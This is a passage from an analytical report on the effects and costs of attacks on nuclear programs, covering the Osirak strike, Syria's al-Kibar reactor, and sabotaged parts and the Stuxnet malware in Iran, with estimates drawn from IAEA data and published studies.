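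Reiter reports that after the attack the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. His sources are Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza. Hamza is a doubtful witness. Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar", and David Albright, a former inspector who had co-written an article with him, came to think he was exaggerating.

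The later figures have independent support. Davis and Kay (1992) used UN inspection results in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* to estimate that Iraq had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and had put $5 billion to $10 billion of equipment and labor into the program between 1981 and 1991. The early figures lack such support. The period covered by the $400 million is also unclear, so comparing it with a ten-year total may exaggerate the growth.

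The strike was not the only cause of that growth. Fields describes progress from 1981 to 1987 as fitful. Iraq adopted a formal plan for a first weapon only in 1988, the year its war with Iran ended, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. When it adopted the plan, Iraq expected to have domestically enriched uranium soon. It might well have expanded the program then even if Israel had never attacked.

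### How near a bomb Iraq was in 1991

Under the 1988 plan, Iraq was to have its first weapon by the summer of 1991, but it was well behind schedule. It had pursued several methods of enriching uranium at the same time. The most advanced was electromagnetic separation, which sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The paths of the lighter uranium-235 atoms bend more sharply, so they can be collected separately. Iraq had also bought centrifuge technology from West Germany, but by August 1990 it had only one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000.

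Davis and Kay judged that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, or mid-1992 to mid-1993 if counted from the start of the war in January 1991. Jafar himself estimated 1993 or 1994, and Albright expected enough material for two bombs by 1995. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that estimates of the time to a bomb ranged from months to three or four years, because inspectors lacked documents and the Iraqis gave inconsistent answers.

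The shortest estimates assume a crash program that Iraq began after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq planned to seize the reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. It had about 14 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent, which would have yielded at most 12 kilograms at 93 percent. France had supplied the other half, 12 kilograms of fuel for Osirak that the strike had left behind. The total of 24 kilograms was almost exactly the IAEA's figure for one bomb. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives April 1991 as the date for turning the metal into a weapon. That date was very optimistic, because the plan needed about 50 centrifuges and Iraq had not yet mastered producing the gas to feed them.

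Iraq had also not finished designing a weapon. Its engineers still had to perfect the shaped explosives for an implosion bomb, build a device to start the chain reaction, and make the weapon light enough for a missile. Reiter argues that these problems would have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991 even if Israel had not bombed Osirak.

### The best case for the strike

Tamsett argues that Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 shows that the strike worked. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and it never solved the supply and engineering problems that followed. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, accepting that enrichment was harder and slower. If Osirak was meant for training, the strike also cost Iraq the experience it needed to run a secret reactor. Iraq started planning one in 1985, called Project 182, but gave it up around 1988 without getting beyond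 theoretical studies.

Reiter replies that a secret reactor would probably not have been ready by 1991 even without the strike. Iraq had no heavy water for one and had barely begun to study how to make it, and it planned to salvage pumps and heat exchangers from the wreck of Osirak. His argument is convincing for 1991 but less so for later years. Without the war, ten years' experience of running Osirak might have helped Iraq build a plutonium reactor faster in the 1990s.

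Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, argues that Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor won only a limited delay, but that this was enough because Iraq went to war with the United States before it had a bomb and then lost its program. A small delay can be decisive if something else ends the program in the meantime, but Israel could not have known that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later. The argument also holds only if Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb by 1991, which the state of its weapon design makes unlikely.

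### What bombing missed and inspectors found

By 1991 Soviet intelligence officers had taught Iraq to hide its nuclear program by dispersing and disguising its factories, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair. NTI counts 10 major nuclear installations and more than 20 supporting factories.

American and allied aircraft bombed Iraq's known nuclear sites in January and February 1991 but missed significant parts of the enrichment program because intelligence was incomplete. The Arms Control Association credits the inspectors who followed with destroying the rest. The inspectors found an electromagnetic separation factory, European centrifuge technology and plans for an implosion bomb. The United States had used electromagnetic separation in the Second World War and then abandoned it as wasteful, so few analysts had expected Iraq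 to revive it.

The inspectors succeeded because Iraq, having lost a war, had accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. They had the authority to enter undeclared sites and destroy what they found. Wartime bombing and the inspections together ended the program, which Israel's strike on a single reactor had not done. But neither the war nor the ceasefire was mainly about nuclear weapons, so it would be misleading to attribute their entire cost to stopping Iraq's bomb.

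### Syria's reactor, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American officials later said it was an unfinished nuclear reactor that North Korea had helped build. Syria denied this. IAEA inspectors visited in 2008 and found traces of chemically processed uranium, but Syria refused them further access, according to Global Security Review's *The Pitfalls of Offensive Counterproliferation* (2026). Syria never rebuilt the reactor, and there is no public sign that it started a secret enrichment program as Iraq had.

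Syria most likely did not rebuild its reactor because it couldn't. Iraq had oil money and could assemble thousands of scientists, while Syria had depended on North Korea for its reactor. Yiftah Shapir, an Israeli military analyst, told +972 Magazine (*Don't believe Bibi*) that a Syrian nuclear weapon would have taken decades of work by thousands of technicians the country did not have. Braut-Hegghammer's brief makes the general point that a state with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding another supplier. After the United States exposed the project, Syria would also have found it much harder to buy another reactor in secret.

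Israel also chose a better target in Syria than in Iraq. By most accounts, the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was a copy of North Korea's plutonium reactor, which is the gas-cooled graphite type that France had refused to sell Iraq. If so, it was far better suited to making plutonium than Osirak. It also had no foreign inspectors who might have stopped its misuse. Destroying it removed something that Syria needed for a bomb and could not replace.

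Israel's official silence in 2007 may also have helped. In 1981 Prime Minister Menachem Begin had announced the strike on Osirak the next day, although military intelligence had advised him to blame Iran. In 2007 Israel did not officially contradict Syria's claim that the target was an ordinary military building, so Syria's president could ignore the attack without openly accepting a humiliation. The silence probably did more to avoid retaliation than to keep Syria from rebuilding, since Syria lacked the engineers to rebuild even if humiliation had made it want to. After 2011 Syria was fighting a civil war, so the absence of a new reactor in later years is weak evidence of the strike's effect.

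### Delay and cost, with and without backlash

The 1991 war ended Iraq's program, so both dates used to calculate the delay are estimates. Projections for fissile material suggest that without the war, Iraq would have had its first bomb around 1994. Barak's figure of 15 years would then mean that without the strike on Osirak, Iraq would have had a bomb in 1979, before France delivered the reactor. If the first bomb had come as late as 1999, the date without the strike would be 1984. That would have required Osirak to perform as well as Israel feared, inspectors to notice nothing, and the weapon design to be finished years earlier than seems plausible.

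The table gives results under more realistic assumptions. The first two rows exclude backlash by assuming that Iraq would have worked just as hard without the strike. The last two include backlash by assuming that, without the strike, Iraq would have started its secret program two or seven years later and then worked at the same pace. A seven-year delay would have moved the start to 1988, when the war with Iran ended.

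| Iraq without the strike | First bomb without the strike | Delay from the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Makes plutonium unnoticed, finishes weapon design in 1992 | 1992 | 2 years |
| Inspectors block plutonium, so Iraq enriches uranium in secret from 1981 | 1994 | None |
| Starts secret enrichment in 1983 | 1996 | –2 years |
| Starts secret enrichment in 1988 | 2001 | –7 years |

The first row is the least likely of the four because Iraq would have had to deceive the French for years. The estimate in the last row is probably too long, because Iraq could have bought better technology and avoided some mistakes in a later program. The strike most likely either did not delay a bomb or brought it forward by a few years, although a delay of a year or two is possible.

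There is no published figure for Israel's full cost, but a rough estimate is about $15 million to $60 million, most of it for intelligence. This assumes that an hour of flying cost $5,000 to $20,000 in 1981 dollars, that training took 600 to 1,000 hours, and that 50 to 200 people worked on the intelligence for five years at $40,000 a year each. The attack itself, including the bombs, cost at most about $1 million.

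If rebuilding the reactor would have cost $100 million to $300 million, the destruction-to-construction ratio was between 0.05 and 0.6, so destroying it was cheaper than rebuilding it. Israel's cost was also only 0.2 to 1.2 percent of what Iraq went on to spend on its secret program. In 2009 an Iraqi member of parliament wanted to claim at least $1 billion from Israel, according to NTI (2009), but this was a demand for compensation, not an estimate of the damage.

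The cost of each month of delay from Israel's strike depends on the backlash. If the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb by two years, each month cost $0.6 million to $2.5 million. If it caused no delay or brought the bomb closer, there is no cost per month to calculate. The sabotage at La Seyne looks cheaper. If it cost $0.2 million to $1 million and delayed the reactor by six months, each month cost at most about $170,000. But that is the cost of delaying the reactor, and if the reactor was not going to produce a bomb, the sabotage did not delay one.

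Neither the attacker's costs nor the price of Syria's reactor is public. A few aircraft with small bombs destroyed a reactor that must have taken years to build, so the attacker probably spent far less than Syria did, unless the intelligence was very expensive. The delay in getting plutonium has lasted since 2007. It is unknown how long the attack delayed a bomb, because no one has shown that Syria had a plant to extract the plutonium or a design for a weapon.

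Backlash also made it harder to attack Iraq's program again. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's only large reactor with eight bombers. Ten years later, the United States and its allies bombed Iraq for almost six weeks and still missed much of the nuclear program.

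## Faulty parts and Stuxnet in Iran, 2000–2010

Iran's enrichment program grew out of the same trade in centrifuge technology as Pakistan's. Khan's network sold Iran a centrifuge design and some of the parts, and Iran kept smuggling in what it could not make. Foreign intelligence services used this trade to send Iran faulty equipment. From about 2007, they also attacked its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, with Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges by changing how they ran. By most accounts, the United States and Israel created Stuxnet together.

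The evidence on Natanz is unusually good because IAEA inspectors counted the centrifuges and measured the uranium every few months throughout the attack. Even so, estimates of the delay range from two years to almost nothing, and one analyst thinks the attack helped Iran.

### Doctored parts before Stuxnet

In 2000 the CIA tried to give Iran plans containing hidden errors for a firing set, which delivers the electrical pulse that detonates a bomb's explosives. The journalist James Risen, who revealed the operation in a 2006 book, wrote that a Russian engineer working for the agency left the plans at an Iranian office in Vienna. Risen thought the plans might have helped Iran, because the Russian had spotted a problem and mentioned it in a covering letter. American prosecutors later disputed this. There is no public evidence that Iran built anything from the plans, so there is no delay to measure.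 If Iran halted its weapons program in 2003, as US agencies believe, the errors could have disrupted it for at most three years.

In 2007, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that about 50 centrifuges had blown up in 2006 because someone had tampered with imported power equipment. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) mention what is probably the same case in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* They write that a foreign intelligence service reportedly sabotaged the Natanz pilot plant's Turkish frequency converters, which set the centrifuges' speed, and that the damage was limited. Iran had resumed tests at the pilot plant in February 2006 and started the main plant in February 2007, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010). The explosion can therefore hardly have delayed the main plant by more than a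 few months.

The total effect of such parts is hard to estimate because Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Albright and Stricker, in *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, put the failure rate at about 10 percent a year. They list sabotaged imports among the program's problems, along with sanctions, poor manufacturing and foreign infiltration of the smuggling networks. Engineers could not easily tell from a shattered rotor whether a part had been sabotaged or badly made. Iran changed its suppliers of frequency converters several times, and an Iranian company began making them too, but nobody has shown that sabotage was the reason.

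### How Stuxnet damaged centrifuges

Almost all the centrifuges at Natanz were IR-1s, copies of an old Pakistani model. An IR-1 is about two meters long and consists of four thin aluminum tubes joined by flexible steel sections. It spins at about 63,000 revolutions per minute, and a small extra load can break it.

The earlier version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure in Iran's centrifuges. Each centrifuge has valves that cut it off from its neighbors if it starts to vibrate. When these valves cut off several centrifuges in one stage of a cascade, gas builds up in the others, so Iranian engineers had added an exhaust valve to each stage to release it. According to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, an analysis by a German specialist in industrial control systems, the malware closed the cascade's outlets and kept the exhaust valves shut while gas continued to flow in. The rising pressure put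 more stress on the rotors. Meanwhile, the control-room screens looped 21 seconds of normal readings.

This version was apparently active by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up its first 2,952 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It affected six of every 18 cascades. No one outside the operation seems to know how many centrifuges it broke, if any.

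The later version, from 2009, drove the rotors for 15 minutes towards a speed about a third above normal. The wall of an IR-1 rotor normally moves at about 334 meters per second. At the malware's top speed it would move at 443, and the stress in it would be about three quarters higher, because stress grows with the square of the speed. Albright and colleagues put the breaking point of the aluminum at 440 to 450 meters per second. But the rotors speed up slowly, and the group's calculation implies that after 15 minutes the rotors would have reached only 94 to 98 percent of the top speed. That might still have broken them, because a long rotor vibrates violently at certain speeds, and one of these may lie in that range.

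About 27 days later, the malware sent commands to slow the rotors almost to a stop and then speed them up again, a sequence that took 50 minutes in all. A rotor passes through several of its dangerous speeds on the way down and again on the way up, and it can break each time. Here too the machines may not have had time to respond fully, and Albright and colleagues think the rotors may have lost less than a fifth of their speed before the attack ended.

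Operators saw nothing unusual on their screens. The later version switched off the warnings and suspended the program that updated the speed readings, so any display would have kept showing the last normal value. This was a cruder deception than the recorded loop, which only the earlier version used, though many writers attribute it to both. Langner points out that staff could probably have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down together if they had taken off their ear protection.

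### Why the attackers changed their approach

Langner concluded that the attackers began with the complicated method and later replaced it with a simpler one that was much easier to detect. He had first thought that the two attacks ran together, and then assumed, as one would expect, that the simpler one came first.

He offers several reasons. The pressure attack was so intricate that a small change at the plant could have made it useless, and Iran did change the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades. The attack may have achieved nothing, or broken machines only by accident. The attackers may also have lost their direct access to the plant, since they designed the later version to spread more widely. His most ambitious explanation is that a small group of specialists began the operation to slow Iran down, and then a larger part of the American government took it over as a field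 test of a new kind of weapon and worried less about discovery.

The code shows that the attackers became less careful, but not why. Langner's larger theory, that they were thinking about the future of warfare, is possible, but a simpler explanation fits the same facts. Iran may have changed its cascades so that the old method no longer worked, and the attackers would then have needed a new one.

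Langner is more convincing on what the two versions had in common. Both avoided destroying everything at once. The pressure attack stopped before the gas solidified, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges and shown the engineers that something was badly wrong. The speed attack left the plant's protective valves working. Langner infers that the attackers wanted to shorten the machines' lives and make Iranian engineers doubt their own competence. He also argues that breaking every running centrifuge would not have gained more time, because Iran had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in stock in the summer of 2010.

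### How many centrifuges broke

The inspectors' job was to make sure that no uranium left with the broken machines, and they had no right to ask why the machines had failed, so their reports record the damage only indirectly. In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges, its most up to then, in cascades of 164. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades in its second group, which the inspectors called A26. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines.

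The roughly 1,000 centrifuges lost were 12 percent of those installed in November but about 20 percent of the number that had been enriching uranium in June, so "a tenth" and "a fifth" of Iran's centrifuges can both describe the same loss. At the usual failure rate, about 200 would have broken in three months, so the excess was roughly 800.

The table shows how many cascades Iran was feeding with uranium. The 2009 figures for the whole plant assume that all 18 cascades of the first group were running, as Albright and colleagues imply. Later figures come from the IAEA, including its reports of November 2010 (IAEA 2010) and February 2011 (IAEA 2011).

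| Date | Cascades being fed in A26 | Cascades being fed in the whole plant |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 30 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 28 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 24 |
| January 31, 2010 | 6 | 23 |
| November 5, 2010 | not given | 29 |
| February 20, 2011 | not given | 31 |

*Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) reports that the number of operating centrifuges fell 23 percent between mid-2009 and mid-2010, which matches the drop from 30 cascades to 23.

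Stuxnet probably caused much of the damage. Its code contains the IR-1's normal speed and nearly the exact speed at which the rotor breaks. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", and another Iranian official dated the attack to around mid-2009. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the kinds of frequency converter that the malware targeted. A bad batch of parts in A26 could also explain the breakage, though not why those machines had run for months before failing.

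Some of the decline may also have come too early for Stuxnet to have caused it. Iran had already stopped feeding two cascades by August 2009. If the malware reached Iranian computers in mid-2009 and took months to get into the plant, as Albright and colleagues think possible, something else probably caused that first drop.

Sources also conflict on when the centrifuges broke. The K1 Project's *Cyber-warfare slows down Iran's nuclear program*, a Columbia University summary of reporting by David Sanger of The New York Times, puts the destruction of a fifth of the centrifuges after the malware's discovery in the summer of 2010. The inspectors' figures put the main wave of breakage at least four months before the discovery, and the number of cascades being fed rose that autumn. Iran stopped all enrichment for about a week in November 2010. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran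 Safeguards Report*, raised the possibility that Stuxnet was responsible, but Iran never gave a reason. At that autumn's production rate, a week's halt would have reduced output by about 30 kilograms of enriched uranium.

### The output of enriched uranium

If broken centrifuges delayed Iran's stockpile, the plant should have made less low-enriched uranium than it otherwise would have. The inspectors reported the total made since 2007 as a weight of uranium hexafluoride gas, about two thirds of which is uranium. Monthly output is the difference between successive totals divided by the number of months between them.

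The total was 839 kilograms in November 2008 and 1,808 a year later. Iran estimated that it made another 257 kilograms between November 23, 2009, and January 29, 2010, when most of the damage seems to have occurred. The total reached 2,803 kilograms by August 6, 2010, according to the IAEA (2010), and 3,135 by October 17. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) is the source of the 2011 figure. Each block in the chart stands for 10 kilograms a month.

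| Period | Output, kg | Months | Kg per month | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 – November 2009 | 969 | 12.2 | 80 | ████████ |
| November 2009 – January 2010 | 257 | 2.2 | 115 | ███████████▌ |
| January – August 2010 | 738 | 6.2 | 119 | ████████████ |
| August – October 2010 | 332 | 2.4 | 140 | ██████████████ |
| Year to October 2011 | not given | 12 | about 150 | ███████████████ |

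Output never fell below its earlier level, and it rose sharply in the weeks when centrifuges were breaking. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* also reports a rise, from 86 to 117 kilograms a month, with one fewer cascade enriching.

Inspectors' measurements confirm the increase. At first they could confirm only 159 of the 257 kilograms, because the rest was still in the plant's pipes and cold traps, but in October 2010 they verified the total of 3,135 kilograms. Between the two verified totals, output averaged 123 kilograms a month. The apparent jump after August 2010 is less certain because it comes from comparing a verified total with an Iranian estimate.

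Iran could lose so many machines without losing output because it had far more than it was using. On January 29, 2010, it was feeding uranium into only 3,772 of its 8,610 installed centrifuges. Each cascade also produced more. In the autumn of 2009, about 26 cascades made 86 kilograms a month, or 3.3 each, while in 2010 about 23 made 123, or 5.3 each. The reports do not explain the improvement. Operators may have moved good machines and spare parts to the cascades they were using, or the 2009 figure may have been low because many centrifuges in those cascades were already failing.

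It is more useful to compare Iran's output with what it would have produced without the attack, which depends on how fast it would have expanded. Suppose first that Iran would have kept 30 cascades running, as in June 2009, and that each would have produced as much as the cascades that ran in 2010. Between November 23, 2009, and October 17, 2010, Iran made 1,327 kilograms with about 23 cascades. With 30, it would have made about 1,730 kilograms (1,327 × 30/23), so it lost about 400. It would have reached 1,327 kilograms around the beginning of August, so the delay is about two and a half months.

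Now suppose that Iran would have kept expanding. It had gone from no cascades to 30 in the 28 months before June 2009, or about one a month. At that pace it would have had 36 by late November and 46 by the following October, an average of 41, and it had installed enough centrifuges to do this. It would then have made 1,327 × 41/23, or about 2,370 kilograms, about 1,040 more than it did. It would have reached its actual October total in early June, about four and a half months sooner.

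The smaller losses of late 2009 add at most about half a month to either figure. The lower estimate is close to that of the scholar Rebecca Slayton, who puts the delay at under three months.

Both estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. They are based on the assumptions that Stuxnet caused every idle cascade and that those cascades would have worked as well as the ones that ran. If 30 cascades had produced only 3.3 kilograms each, as in the autumn of 2009, Iran would have made 99 kilograms a month, less than it actually did, and the delay would be zero. The Institute also suggests that Iran may have been giving priority to Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant under construction near the city of Qom, in which case some of the cascades would have been idle even without Stuxnet.

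Another sign of damage, lower output per centrifuge, lasted longer. By October 2011 Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges to make 150 kilograms of product a month, according to Albright and Walrond, or about a fifth less per machine than in 2010. Hidden damage to surviving rotors could be the cause, but so could age or poor parts. The plant did, however, use gas more efficiently during the breakage than it had earlier. It fed in 9.8 kilograms for each kilogram of product during the worst breakage and 10.4 over the rest of the period to October 2010, compared with 11.7 from 2007 to November 2009.

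### What each estimate measures

Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. The K1 Project describes this as a delay in Iran reaching weapons capability. Langner estimates two years but doesn't show how he arrived at that figure.

The American reasoning is secret, but a count of working centrifuges suggests a similar delay. Iran was feeding 30 cascades in June 2009 and did not pass that number until some time between November 2010 and February 2011. If it would otherwise have started a 31st cascade in July 2009, it did so 16 to 19 months late. This would be a delay in the size of the plant. Uranium production was delayed much less, because output per cascade rose in the meantime.

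In February 2011 Albright, Brannan and Walrond wrote that the Stuxnet attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up part of a limited supply of centrifuges but had not delayed the growth of the uranium stockpile, as Dawn reported at the time. They are probably right about the expansion, but they seem to have judged the stockpile by comparing Iran's output with its earlier output, which leaves out the uranium that a larger plant would have made.

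Losing centrifuges mattered less because Iran was not running out of parts. Albright and Stricker estimated that it could build 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all, of which some 11,000 were already in place or broken, but by 2013 it had installed about 18,000. Either the estimate was too low or Iran found more material. If the estimate had been right, a thousand machines would have been about 7 or 8 percent of everything Iran could ever make.

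According to the Cato Institute, the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet at best slowed the rate of enrichment for a while. His main argument, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), is that cyberattacks in general are harder to carry out than people suppose and give a modest advantage to states that are already strong. Natanz fits this well, because the attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's valves and rotors, including some that the IAEA did not have.

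Barzashka takes the most skeptical view in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), where she considers the evidence of damage circumstantial and the attack badly timed. She suggests that the attack may have benefited Iran on balance, because other countries believed it had worked while Iran was becoming more capable of building a weapon, according to Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*. She also argues that the malware exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix. Intelligence agencies rejected her conclusion and insisted that Stuxnet had slowed production, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013).

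| Source | Conclusion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| American officials, in the K1 Project's summary | At least 18 months' delay | Time to weapons capability, perhaps judged by working centrifuges |
| Institute for Science and International Security, in Dawn | Expansion slowed, stockpile kept growing | Size of the plant and amount of uranium, separately |
| Lindsay | A temporary slowdown at best | Rate of enrichment |
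| Barzashka | Little harm, possibly a benefit | Iran's overall potential to make weapons |

Barzashka is right that Iran's potential grew. In February 2010, just after the worst of the breakage, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent in a single cascade at the pilot plant. That took it much closer to weapons-grade material than another few hundred kilograms of low-enriched uranium would have. But Iran said it needed the new material to fuel a research reactor in Tehran, and nothing suggests that Stuxnet prompted the decision. The timing alone does not show that the attack caused the growth. To show that Stuxnet helped Iran overall, Barzashka would need evidence that Iran gained more from better security, or from its rivals' complacency, than it lost in broken machines.

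The complacency is at least plausible. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, who had just retired as head of the Mossad, said Iran could not have a bomb before 2015 and mentioned a series of malfunctions. Israel's new chief of military intelligence soon contradicted him, saying Iran could produce bombs within two years. Iran did not go on to build one, but that does not show Dagan was right, since most analysts thought Iran had not decided to build one.

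Her argument about timing is stronger. By November 2009 Iran's low-enriched uranium contained about 42 kilograms of uranium-235, and a bomb made from 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent needs only 22.5 kilograms of it. The attack therefore came too late to deny Iran the starting material for a first bomb. It could still have lengthened the breakout time. With 23 percent fewer centrifuges, the same enrichment takes 30 percent longer, so a breakout that would have taken six months would have taken nearly eight. But Iran was not trying to break out, and by November 2010 it had regained nearly all of that capacity.

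Those two months might have been valuable if Iran had been racing for a bomb while other governments decided how to respond. Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme* reports Barzashka's view that a cyberattack could have given those governments more time once Iran started making weapons-grade uranium. By using Stuxnet earlier, the attackers risked Iran discovering it before they needed it most.

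## What Stuxnet cost its makers and its target

Neither the United States nor Israel has published what it spent on Stuxnet, and outside estimates run from less than $5 million to $2 billion. Two studies compared the attackers' spending with Iran's. One found that Iran spent seven times as much as its attackers, and the other found that the attackers spent perhaps ten times as much as Iran. Their estimates of Iran's spending are roughly the same, and nearly all of the gap comes from what each author counted as part of the attack.

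### A team of ten

The low figure comes from *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. It applies a theory that conflict becomes more common when attacking costs less than defending. Malone estimated the cost of the attack from American pay scales and budgets.

| Item | Basis | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Ten people for four years at $87,644 a year, the midpoint of US government pay for information security | 3.51 |
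| Computers | Twice the average spending per employee at the agency that runs the US nuclear stockpile | 0.24 |
| Test equipment | One centrifuge | 0.02 |
| Secrecy | 25 percent of the items above | 0.94 |
| Total | | 4.71 |

The team size comes from Symantec, a security company that analyzed the code. Its analysts guessed that a core team of five to ten people had written it in six months, but they left out managers, quality control and probably the people who built test systems. Malone assumed ten people working for four years, and the extra time may account for some of the staff Symantec left out. The 25 percent for secrecy comes from a memoir about Lockheed's secret aircraft projects.

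His budget leaves out much of the operation he describes. He mentions extensive reconnaissance of the Iranian network and tests on live centrifuges, but he budgets nothing for spying and includes only one centrifuge, which cannot show what happens to the gas pressure in a cascade. A full cascade of 164 would cost $3.3 million at his price. Stuxnet also used four previously unknown software flaws, which might sell for $100,000 on the open market, according to Bellovin in *The Economics of Cyberwar*. If that is the price of each, adding the flaws and the cascade, with 25 percent for secrecy, brings the total to about $9.3 million, excluding spying.

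To estimate the cost to Iran, Malone needed the country's yearly nuclear budget, which is secret, so he averaged three guesses. Iran would have spent $224 million if its nuclear program took the same share of its economy as the American agency's budget does of the US economy. It would have spent $826 million if it spent 9 percent of its military budget on the program, the average for countries with nuclear weapons. The third guess, $270 million, comes from a speech in which President Ahmadinejad said that the United States had just added 300 times Iran's nuclear budget to its own spending on nuclear weapons.

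The average of these is $440 million, which matches the thesis's table, but the text gives $371 million. Malone then assumed that Iran spent the same share of its budget on security as the American agency did, just under 8 percent, or $34.3 million. Dividing that by the cost of the attack gives his ratio of 1 to 7.3. With a budget of $371 million, Iran's security spending would be about $29 million and the ratio about 1 to 6, so the slip makes little difference.

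Two other choices affect the ratio far more. First, the $34.3 million is one year of security spending, while the cost of the attack covers four years. Over four years Iran would have spent $137 million, and the ratio would be 1 to 29. Second, Malone counted the American agency's whole $770 million security budget, though only $25.3 million of it went to information security. He did so because physical barriers also protected Natanz, whose computers had no connection to the internet. If he had counted only information security, Iran would have spent about $1.1 million a year, or $4.5 million over four years. That is almost exactly what he thinks the attack cost, so the ratio would be about 1 to 1.

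The ratio also does not measure damage. Iran would have paid its guards and technicians whether or not anyone attacked. If it had spent twice as much and stopped Stuxnet completely, Malone's ratio would have risen to almost 1 to 15, and a failed attack would have looked cheaper than the real one. His other case, the 2007 attacks that overwhelmed Estonian websites, has the same problem. He puts their cost at $72,000 and compares it with the $30.5 million a year that the Estonian government, two banks and three news organizations spent on computer security. The ratio of 1 to 424 mostly reflects how many victims he included. Malone calls the Stuxnet estimate very rough and accepts that the true ratio may not be 1 to 7.

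### Spies and engineers

Slayton concluded in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2017) that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she put the totals at hundreds of millions of dollars for the attackers and tens of millions for Iran. She calls these order-of-magnitude estimates and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain any such estimate must be.

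Her figure for Iran is consistent with Malone's $34 million, but her figure for the attackers is at least 20 times his, mainly because she counted the cost of intelligence. In a policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she explains why intelligence was the largest expense. Breaking into a computer is fairly cheap, but using it to break a machine requires detailed knowledge of the machine. Engineers pass much of this knowledge to one another without writing it down, so a hacker cannot steal it from a computer. The attackers have to recruit people at the plant, which is slow and risky, and they also need nuclear engineers who can work out how to use what those people report.

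This seems right for Natanz, but it is harder to say whether it adds up to hundreds of millions of dollars. At Malone's rates, which include computers and secrecy, one person costs about $117,000 a year, so $100 million would pay for about 210 people for four years. That is far more people than anyone needs to write malware, but it is believable for two countries' intelligence services together, especially if they had to build a test plant.

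Slayton also argues that comparing costs alone is misleading, because each side cared about what it stood to gain or lose. She estimates that the nuclear program was worth around $10 billion a year to each side, based partly on the revenue that the United States and Iran were willing to give up over it. That is 10 to 100 times what she thinks the attack cost, so leaders had little reason to care whether it cost $50 million or $500 million.

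Slayton puts the setback from Stuxnet at under three months and calls the attack relatively ineffective. By her own figures, though, it could have been good value for money. If delaying the whole program by a year was worth $10 billion to the attackers, a delay of two and a half months was worth about $2 billion. But the delay was to the uranium stockpile, and it may not have held up the rest of the program.

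### Whether one unusual case proves much

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, welcomed her attempt to count costs but objected to her choice of Stuxnet, calling it "likely an outlier" and saying she gave no good reason for selecting it. In his view, a single case can help develop a theory, but finding out how cyberattacks usually work requires databases of many attacks, and perhaps war games.

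Slayton replied that people study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl because they were important, although neither was typical. Stuxnet damaged machinery through a computer, which many governments would like to do, and scholars had already cited it as proof both that such attacks are easy and that they are hard. She also doubts that better data will come soon, because successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, which are part of the cost. When she asked an organizer of a US National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful break-in takes, he said that nobody had counted, because counting would distract the participants.

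Slayton's reply is a good defense of studying Stuxnet, but it does not show what a typical attack costs. She does not claim to know, since she holds that the balance between attack and defense has to be worked out separately for each pair of opponents. Valeriano's objection applies more strongly to anyone who quotes either study's ratio as a general rule for cyberattacks.

### From $10 million to $1 billion

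Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011) reported that Langner thought Stuxnet had probably cost about $10 million to develop. He said a conventional war would have cost billions of dollars and killed thousands of people to cause the same two-year setback. This compares the cost of a whole war with the cost of writing the malware alone, leaving out the cost of the spying for Stuxnet.

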